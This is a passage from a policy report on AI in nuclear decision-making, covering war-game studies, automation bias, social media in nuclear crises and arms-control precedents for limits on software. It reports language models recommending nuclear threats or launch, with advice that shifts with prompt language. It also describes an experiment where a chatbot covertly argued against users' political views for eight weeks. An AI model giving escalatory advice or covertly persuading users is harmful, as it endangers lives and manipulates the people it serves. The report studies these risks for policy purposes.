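| Payne | Crisis game without a deadline | 17% of games, counting some threats |
| Payne | Crisis game with a deadline | Every game, counting some threats |
| Touchent | Opponent unable to retaliate, questions in English | 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choice of five responses to varied crises | Under 2% of answers |

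The rates are not directly comparable, because a long game gives the model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it only one. No single number describes how aggressive the model is.

Small changes in instructions can also change a model's advice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's scenario, it recommended a launch in 40% of runs when asked in English and in none when asked in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English question to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. A president would probably never see such an instruction, or know that a different one would have produced different advice.

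Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use than Payne, but every model chose to threaten it in 8% to 22% of answers about escalation. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. For 78% of DeepSeek-V3.2's nuclear answers, the model also gave a non-nuclear answer to the same question, so an adviser who received one of those recommendations could often have gotten a different one by asking again. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and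 also chose nuclear use most often.

These studies show that language models can give unstable and sometimes extreme advice, but not how often a leader would follow it, because no human received the advice. In the experiments on automation bias, people did receive advice, but it was about identifying aircraft. A more useful test would give experienced officials a simulated nuclear crisis, vary the quality of the model's advice, and compare their decisions with those of officials who had no model.

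### What would make approval meaningful

The Patriot inquiry suggests that even a short delay could have saved the Tornado. The aircraft experiments do not isolate the effect of time, because the rounds differed in both time limit and aircraft visibility. They also do not show whether an officer with ten minutes checks advice much better than an officer with two.

A reviewer needs independent information to compare with the machine's output, as the officers of 1979 and 1980 had. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about advice and verify it for themselves. On their own, explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

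In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether training with deliberate errors makes people check an automated aid's advice more carefully. The experiment was small and civilian, with 24 people operating a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some risk of relying on it too much remained. Nuclear forces would have to keep such training separate from live displays, since the false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack appeared on live warning screens.

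Nuclear procedures often require two people to agree, but this may not help if both see the same screen. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions or miss events that the automation did not report. Training specifically about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed events. Two officers would probably provide a better check if each had a different source of information.

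**Authority to refuse.** None of these experiments tested what happens when rejecting a machine's advice could damage an officer's career. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, staff will make mistakes even if nobody is personally biased. They suggest studying this in experiments with teams. Until such experiments are done, the case for protecting officers who refuse is based more on common sense than on data.

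A government could test whether its officers judge a machine's recommendations before approving them. In exercises, trainers would plant wrong recommendations among correct ones and record how often officers approved each kind. If officers caught all of 60 planted errors, this would be reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that they missed fewer than 5%. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that they missed fewer than 1%. Even this could overstate their performance, because people who expect planted errors are more alert than people on a quiet night shift.

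### How far limits should reach

The evidence supports a ban on automatic launch, but it also shows that a ban is not enough. An officer with a minute to approve a machine's recommendation may provide little more protection than an automatic system.

The case for limiting decision support is strongest where software recommends a nuclear response during an alarm. Language models give inconsistent answers when asked how to respond, there is no agreed right answer to check them against, and a leader would have only minutes to notice a problem. Governments have good reason to prohibit this use now. If planners use a model to draft options before a crisis, they should at least ask the same question many times, vary the instructions, and show decision-makers how much the answers differed.

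The evidence favours setting conditions on the use of AI warning software over banning it. The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe their data, and the cadets' results suggest that people can learn to resist some bad advice. Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst when time is short and information is ambiguous, as is the case in most nuclear alarms. A state that uses AI to interpret warnings should therefore give officers the original sensor readings and run tests with planted errors to see whether officers use those readings. If officers approve wrong warnings nearly as often as right ones, the state does not have human control over that part of the decision, even if it has pledged to keep it.

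## Whether social media changes leaders' decisions in nuclear crises

There is no public evidence that a social media post has ever brought a leader close to ordering a nuclear strike. But officials in nuclear-armed states have answered posts with nuclear threats, and in 2025 the US president said he had moved submarines because of a Russian official's online statements.

A social media post changes a nuclear decision only if a leader sees it, or feels its effects through advisers or the public, and then acts differently than they otherwise would have. Researchers can count posts fairly easily, but they usually know much less about what a leader read, and least about why the leader acted.

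| Date | Post or message | What leaders knew of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fabricated story of an Israeli nuclear threat | Pakistan's defence minister believed it | He posted a nuclear warning to Israel |
| September 2017 | False evacuation orders for Americans in South Korea | US commanders heard within an hour, North Korea's knowledge unknown | The US command denied them |
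| January 2018 | Trump's tweet about his "Nuclear Button" | Unknown whether Kim Jong Un read it | No known military response, and a summit in June |
| January 2018 | False missile alert in Hawaii | US commanders had their own sensor data | No military response |
| February 2019 | False footage and videos of a captured Indian pilot | Unknown | Pakistan released the pilot |
| May 2025 | False reports of Indian and Pakistani victories | Unknown | A ceasefire after four days |
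| July 2025 | Medvedev's nuclear threat | Trump replied to it | He said he had ordered two submarines to move |
| November 2026 | False nuclear warnings from hacked Ukrainian and Russian apps | Both governments knew of the hacks | Both told the public the warnings were false |

### Officials who answered a post

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Mohammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry said the next day that the story was entirely false. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* notes that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the job in May.

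This is the clearest known case of a false story changing what a senior official in a nuclear-armed state did, because without it Asif would have had nothing to answer. A Pakistani foreign ministry official complained that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. But the story changed only what Asif said, and there is no public evidence that either country altered the readiness of its forces. He was under no time pressure, which makes his failure to check the story more worrying, although he might have taken more care if he had been deciding on a military response.

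The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites Asif's tweet as evidence that decision-makers can fall for falsified information. It also describes a false report that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. The report was the first result in a Google search on the subject, above several denials, so a reader who tried to check it might have become more convinced it was true.

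The exchange between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev in 2025 may have affected nuclear forces. After Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to negotiate a ceasefire in Ukraine, Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, warned on Telegram about Russia's ability to launch a nuclear strike, according to Semafor's *Trump moves two nuclear submarines following ‘highly provocative’ Russia statements* (2025). He alluded to Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand". A day later, on 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move "just in case these foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that", the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported.

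Outsiders do not know whether any submarine moved. The US Navy and the Pentagon declined to comment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025). Trump did not specify in his post whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks Trump probably meant submarines with ballistic missiles and that the order probably raised their readiness somewhat. Russia did not visibly respond with its own forces, and its spokesman urged everyone to be "very, very cautious with nuclear rhetoric".

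Lavikainen argues that Trump's reply to Medvedev's threat was a calculated signal rather than an impulse. The message was more careful than most of Trump's posts and gave Medvedev's title correctly, and Trump later said that "we" had not thought the threat appropriate. This evidence is weak, because advisers could have polished the wording of a decision that Trump had already made in anger. Trump would probably have learned of the threat from news reports anyway. Social media made the exchange quicker and more public, but it is hard to say whether he would have acted differently without it.

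### Misread signals in Korea

During the crisis of 2017 and 2018, American officials repeatedly worried that North Korea would mistake a message for a sign of war. Sometimes the officials themselves could not tell what a message meant. On 26 July 2017 Trump used Twitter to announce a ban on transgender people in the armed forces. His first tweet said that, after consulting his generals, the US government "will not accept or allow", and he did not finish the sentence for nine minutes. During that time the Pentagon reportedly began to worry that he was about to announce strikes on North Korea (Fortune, 2017).

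On 21 September, two days after Trump threatened at the United Nations to "totally destroy" North Korea, some US troops and their relatives received false evacuation messages by text and on Facebook. The messages told families and non-emergency civilian staff to leave South Korea. Hayes (2018), in *US FORCES KOREA*, explains that North Korea could take an evacuation as a sign that the United States intended to attack.

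Stars and Stripes (2017), a newspaper for the US military, reported that only "a handful" of troops and families received the messages. Commanders learned of the hoax within an hour and had no reports of anyone trying to leave. It is not publicly known whether North Korea noticed. If the aim was to start a visible exodus, the hoax failed because the recipients checked with their commanders.

A genuine evacuation announcement might have been more dangerous than a false one. In his book *Fear*, the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that Trump drafted a tweet in early 2018 saying that the United States would pull the families of its troops out of South Korea. Trump never sent it. According to Woodward's account in Stars and Stripes (2018), word had come through a back channel to North Korea that its leaders would see an evacuation as preparation for an attack. The White House called the book "fabricated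 stories", and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis denied remarks that Woodward attributed to him.

CNN (2018) had already reported that Trump told his national security adviser early that year to arrange an evacuation, and that senior officials feared North Korea would see it as a move towards war. This supports Woodward's account of the plan, but in CNN's version the order would have gone out as a presidential memorandum. The main danger therefore came from the evacuation itself, though a tweet would have added to that danger by leaving officials no time to object.

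The effect of Trump's public threats is harder to assess. In January 2018 he answered a speech by Kim Jong Un by tweeting that his own nuclear button was "much bigger & more powerful". The two men met in Singapore five months later, so the tweet did not prevent diplomacy. But nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim read it or took it seriously. In a novel by Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, a Trump tweet leads Kim to launch nuclear weapons. Williams and Drew treat the novel as a thought experiment.

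The Korean cases show that American officials feared a misreading, and had reasons to. They do not show that North Korea misread anything.

### Public anger in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought twice in the social media era under intense public pressure. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and on 26 February India bombed a target inside Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. Videos of the injured pilot spread widely in both countries, as did false material, including video game footage that people presented as film of the Indian strike. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March, and the fighting subsided.

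Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army chief told Pompeo that this was untrue and feared that India was doing the same. If Pompeo's account is right, both sides misjudged each other's nuclear forces while many false posts were circulating. But Pompeo did not blame social media for those beliefs, and American officials calmed both sides through private calls.

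The 2025 crisis followed a similar course. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, and India struck Pakistan on 7 May. Besides the false television reports of an attack on Karachi, a forged video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Other posts claimed that India had hit a nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and released radiation. An Indian air marshal denied that India had struck the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation leak. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

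Both governments retaliated more slowly than people posted on social media. India waited 12 days in 2019 and 15 days in 2025, which gave officials time to plan and consult other countries. In both crises, the governments de-escalated while false reports were still spreading. Some of those reports may even have made de-escalation easier, because people who believed their side had won had less reason to demand more fighting.

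That does not rule out an effect on the decision to strike in the first place. Politicians respond to public opinion about war. In an experiment published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described a hypothetical crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they said about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public.

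The experiment supports only half of the argument, because it did not test whether social media had created public opinion. Indians would have been angry about the killings of 2019 and 2025 without it. Jablanski and colleagues discuss two other researchers who disagree about how much false stories could add to such anger. Kelly Greenhill argues that rumours and propaganda can create resolve that did not exist before, and that leaders who make threats in public may find it hard to back down. Ben O'Loughlin doubts that disinformation easily penetrates long-standing social networks, but thinks it could be powerful for mobilising people.

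Counting posts cannot settle whether social media changes leaders' decisions in nuclear crises. Jablanski and colleagues describe Kate Starbird's study of more than 1.3 million tweets about NATO, which found Russian accounts mixing with and amplifying a left-wing network critical of the alliance. The study shows who spread the messages, but not whether they changed readers' minds or any government's policy. Other research has found that false stories travel much faster on Twitter than true ones, but people can share a story without believing it.

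### Experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments with AI chatbots give better evidence about how much messages can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human. The AI moved opinions about 13 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points more, and ordinary people 4.7.

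The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

In another set of survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

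Persuasion is much weaker when people have not set out to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

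| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from chance. It was small partly because the subject never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in the hidden persuasion group. But even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations per person, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The rest of the gap exists because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

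These results suggest that a single social media post would change few minds, because a post is usually more like a passing remark or an advertisement than a long conversation. A nuclear crisis could be different, because people would already be talking about it and might ask a chatbot whether a video was real or how their government should respond. There would then be many more opportunities for hidden persuasion than in an experiment about basic income.

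All three studies measured the opinions of ordinary people, so they are mainly evidence about public pressure. They don't show how easily an AI could persuade a president to launch, because a president in a crisis has intelligence briefings, advisers who disagree with one another and personal responsibility for the result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. That lead is still substantial, but these people were also members of the public.

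### False warnings and public corrections

On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The official correction took 38 minutes, but Hawaii congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard tweeted that the alert was false after about 12. Many people first learned it was false from her tweet, according to Miller's *Live Tweeting Nuclear War*.

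The false alert came from an official system, and social media helped to correct it. US Pacific Command had confirmed within a few minutes that there was no missile, so the alert did not put pressure on American commanders as the sensor displays of 1979 and 1980 had. The incident is a good example of public information calming a frightened population, but it is weaker evidence that such information calms leaders, who in this case already knew the truth.

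Hackers caused a similar scare in November 2026, this time on purpose and during a war. At about 10:48 p.m. on 1 November, a Ukrainian air raid app began sending false warnings of radiation, street fighting in Kyiv and a strike by an Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Around three hours later, the app of Russia's emergencies ministry sent users an alert that nuclear warheads had been launched across the country, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026).

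The Ukrainian messages appeared genuine and used the app's familiar voice. Ukraine's air force quickly told people to ignore them, and the developers switched off notifications (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*). Russia's ministry also confirmed that its app had sent false information, and said its public alert system was working normally (Meduza, 2026, *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine*). Antoniuk describes the Russian hack as retaliation for the Ukrainian one, but Lister, Vlasova and Chernova (2026), in *Fake warnings of nuclear attack*, write that it is unclear whether the two were linked.

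No public evidence suggests that either government thought the warnings signalled a real attack. Military warning centres do not depend on these apps. The greater danger was that one government would see the other country's people running for shelter and wonder what their government knew. A quick denial reduces that risk, but only if the other government believes it.

Forgeries can also circulate for months without any known effect on a government. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Labeled 'Iran Attacks A Nuclear Site'* (September 2026) examined a video of a supposed Iranian attack on an Israeli nuclear site. A detection tool rated it 98.4% likely to be AI-generated. People had been sharing it since at least March.

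There is no published case of warning officers using a false social media post to confirm an attack. States would probably keep such a mistake secret, so the lack of cases is less reassuring than it would be for public threats. The influence of open-source material on warning therefore remains mostly theoretical.

### How far the record should reassure

Sceptics can point out that leaders in the most serious crises seem to have relied on information from outside social media. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump tweeted that Iran had made "a very big mistake", and officials on both sides exchanged threats online. By his own account, he cancelled a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because a general told him that about 150 people would die. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the case shows that a president who posts constantly can still reverse a decision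 because of a military briefing.

Faster public information might also have helped in earlier crises. Williams and Drew note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vladimir Putin could not reach George W. Bush to ask why US forces had gone on higher alert. A clear public statement could have given him the reason.

Sherwood and Withorne conclude from their study of the war in Ukraine that government statements and policies drive escalation, while experts and investigators mostly help the public understand it. This is plausible, but their method could hardly have led to a different conclusion, because they chose which periods to study from a list of official statements and did not examine whether posts had influenced the officials.

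The absence of a disaster is also weaker evidence than it appears, because there have been so few serious tests. Suppose the relevant ones are the Korean crisis, the two crises between India and Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine. If a post had a 10% chance of tipping each of them into nuclear use, there would still be a 66% chance of getting through all four safely. The record so far therefore cannot rule out a 10% risk, which would be intolerable.

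### Which influence has the best evidence

The best-supported danger is that a leader or minister will react directly to something online. Asif made a nuclear threat after seeing a false story, and Trump answered a real threat with an order that may have changed the readiness of nuclear forces. Each response can be traced to a particular statement. Both cases also suggest that the most likely result is a rash public signal that other governments have to interpret, rather than a launch.

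The evidence for public pressure is the next strongest. Politicians respond to public opinion about using force, and conversations with AI can change opinions, but nobody has shown that social media changed the outcome of a nuclear crisis through public pressure. The evidence that foreign leaders misread posts consists mostly of American officials' fears that they would. It could become much stronger if North Korean, Indian or Pakistani records ever showed how leaders there interpreted posts.

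Mock alarms with simulated social media posts could test these influences directly if senior officials took part as well as warning officers. Trainers would also need to vary the quality of the official intelligence, since a false post is probably most dangerous when a leader has little other information.

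## What arms control precedents show, and whether limits on software can be verified

Since 1963, rival nuclear powers have made agreements to avoid accidental war, often without inspections. Most of the successful ones covered things that each side could see or hear for itself, such as messages, ships and missile launches. A country has no comparable way to notice a change in the software of a rival's warning centre.

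### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick way to exchange messages. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a hotline. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), each promised to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The hotline carried text instead of speech, in English from Washington and Russian from Moscow. Each side supplied the keys for decoding its own messages, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

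The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to keep the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The hotline was used again during the 1973 war. A hotline needs no verification, because a leader who distrusts a message can compare it with other evidence, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

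China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. Su and colleagues suggest similar AI hotlines for other pairs of states, especially India and Pakistan.

The nuclear risk reduction centres have the more routine job of exchanging notifications that other agreements require. In the early 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted the superpowers to create centres that would help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The agreement of September 1987 was narrower, and it placed one centre in the US State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centres have no role in managing crises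 and are separate from the hotline, which is reserved for heads of government.

In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that the US and Russian centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty. Their staff test the line every two hours, and it stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when most other contacts became rare.

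Gottemoeller, the lead US negotiator of New START, and Zhukov base their case for the centres on two incidents. On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that US forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching for missiles. President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert.

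Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have passed the Norwegian notice to the right people. This is plausible, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry. Two incidents cannot show how much the centres have reduced the risk of war, but they do suggest that a channel works better in an emergency if its staff already use it every day. A channel for AI incidents could therefore also carry routine messages, such as notices of tests.

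### Notices of accidents, missile tests and exercises

An American-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is the closest precedent for dealing with faults in warning software. Each government promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of unidentified objects detected by its warning system, or signs of interference with that system, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

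A government could apply the same rule to a false alarm from an AI model. But under the agreement each side judged for itself which incidents were serious enough to report, and neither could inspect the other's warning centres. After the American false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters, so the duty to notify had evidently not removed Soviet suspicions.

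The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 limited behaviour instead of weapons. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

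Neither navy had to give up a ship or reveal a secret, and the crews could see when someone broke the rules. Su and colleagues therefore suggest the agreement as a model for rules on how AI-enabled military systems behave. Their examples include American, Australian and British tests of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Rules on safe distances would work well for unmanned craft, which other ships can observe, but would not help with software that is used indoors and affects only what an officer believes.

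Another of their models, a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, is more relevant to nuclear command. Among other things, it prohibited interference with the other side's command and control networks that could injure personnel or damage equipment. It was written for peacetime encounters between forces operating near each other, before cyber operations became common, but it is a useful precedent for a promise not to interfere with a rival's NC3.

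In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range land-based or submarine-launched missiles. The stated aim in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1988) is to reduce the risk of nuclear war from misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to Russian Life (2009). A later agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year.

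States have continued to give notice of missile launches even as relations have worsened. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. They are also easy to check, because satellites detect launches whether or not they were announced. States could likewise announce large tests of warning software, particularly tests that simulate an attack. But a rival would not see an unannounced test, so it could not tell whether a state was reporting all such tests or only the harmless ones.

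India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005. Each gives at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests and keeps launch sites at least 40 kilometres from the border and planned impact areas at least 70. Under a second agreement, signed in 2007, each must immediately report an accident with its nuclear weapons that could spread radiation across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. Under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they have also exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several crises.

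In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later. Neither agreement clearly applied, because the 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles and the missile carried no nuclear warhead. An agreement on AI incidents could leave a similar gap if it covered only software that a state officially classed as nuclear.

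### The warning centre that never opened

In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to create a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there side by side, with data from both countries' warning systems on missile and space launches around the world. If one country's sensors detected a launch, its officers could have asked whether the other country's sensors had too.

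The two countries had already tried the idea on a small scale. Russian officers spent the turn of the year 2000 with American colleagues at a temporary centre in Colorado, because many people feared that computers would misread the new date. The permanent centre never opened. The governments first disagreed about taxes and legal liability for the building work, and then their relations deteriorated.

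A shared centre could be particularly useful against AI errors, since the two countries would probably use different sensors and software. It would work best for a launch by a third country or an object, such as falling debris, that one system had mistaken for a missile. If Russia were the suspected attacker, a Russian report that nothing had happened would be weak evidence, because a government planning a surprise attack would send the same report.

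The failure in Moscow also shows that delay can end a project both presidents want. The centre didn't require either of them to give up any weapons, but lawyers and officials took so long over it that it stopped being politically possible.

### Pledges that nobody could check

A nuclear missile's target is stored as data in a computer, so the detargeting pledges of 1994 come closest to an existing limit on nuclear software. That January, Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. Russia made similar arrangements with Britain and China, and the United States made one with China in 1998.

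The detargeting pledges did almost nothing to limit the ability to attack, because nobody could verify them and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Bruce Blair, the American expert on nuclear command, argued that a Russian missile fired by accident would return to its wartime target automatically.

Retargeting missiles was more useful as a safety measure. The United States set its missiles to land in the open ocean, so one launched by mistake would be much less likely to destroy a city. The United States could be sure of its own settings without inspecting Russia's, and Russia benefited even if it kept its own missiles aimed at the United States. A pledge to keep people in control of launch is similar, because a state that honors it reduces the risk from its own mistakes.

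A pledge about computer networks has also had a mixed record. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by groups in China had fallen, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Companies could detect some of the thefts, and states could similarly detect some violations of a promise not to intrude on their warning networks. They could not check a promise about another state's own decision-support software this way.

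### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has sometimes told rivals about its safety measures so that they would copy them. It began fitting electronic locks to some of its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained the principle of the locks without revealing their design.

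Sharing the locks themselves was harder. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal, but American officials disagreed about whether to share the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

Su and colleagues cite the locks as a precedent for nuclear-armed partners developing common frameworks to assess the risks of AI, although they date the locks to the 1980s. The history supports exchanging methods more than software. A state could explain how it plants false warnings in exercises to test its officers, and a rival could build its own test without trusting foreign code. Sharing the warning software itself would be riskier, because an enemy might learn how to deceive the system.

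### Bans before deployment

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban, a protocol to a UN convention on conventional weapons, covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers to measure distance and guide weapons. It does not provide for inspections. More than 100 states have joined, and there is no public evidence that any army has used blinding lasers on a large scale.

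Negotiators defined blinding laser weapons by their purpose, which avoided a ban on a technology with many other uses. States could similarly ban software designed to launch nuclear weapons without human approval. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, and soldiers' injuries would be evidence that the lasers had been used, whereas an automated launch system could stay hidden until it fired.

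The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much less encouraging precedent. It also bans a class of weapon without providing for inspections, and laboratories can use the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, and Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

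The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the treaty, because it thought they had little military value and it could deter attacks in other ways. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not make the United States regret its decision. A state that sees no use for automated launch could also give it up on its own, but one that secretly wants such a system could sign the ban and build it anyway.

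The superpowers missed an earlier chance to limit missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States flight-tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, while the Soviet Union was still behind. In the 1970 arms control talks, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment but insisted on inspections, which Moscow was known to oppose. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let it catch up on testing. The 1972 treaties set no limit on multiple warheads, and Soviet missiles were carrying them within a few years.

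One missile could now threaten several silos, which gave both sides more reason to strike first. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, later regretted not having thought harder about the consequences.

A ban on multiple-warhead missiles would have been easiest to check before testing was complete, because each side could watch the other's test flights. Afterwards, nobody could count the warheads under a missile's nose cone from outside. States may likewise find it easier to rule out an automated function before anyone has built it and planners depend on it. But they would have no visible tests to watch, because engineers can test decision software in an ordinary office.

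### The end of New START

New START partly solved the problem of counting warheads. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

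Russia offered to keep New START's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have started and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

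That November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear* (The Moscow Times, 2026) had relayed a report that their negotiators were discussing a joint commitment on AI in nuclear arsenals. On nuclear weapons, the leaders' declaration repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

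China still rejects three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Perry World House doubts that the old model of superpower treaties can work for three major nuclear powers. An agreement on AI would not have to settle how many weapons each country may have, but it would have to work without the inspectors and regular data exchanges of New START.

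### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Nuclear weapons have physical features that outsiders can measure. In July 1989, American scientists held a radiation detector against a missile launcher on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and confirmed that there was a nuclear warhead inside. Inspectors can't identify software with this kind of measurement, because a computer that recommends a nuclear strike looks the same and uses as much electricity as one that schedules repairs.

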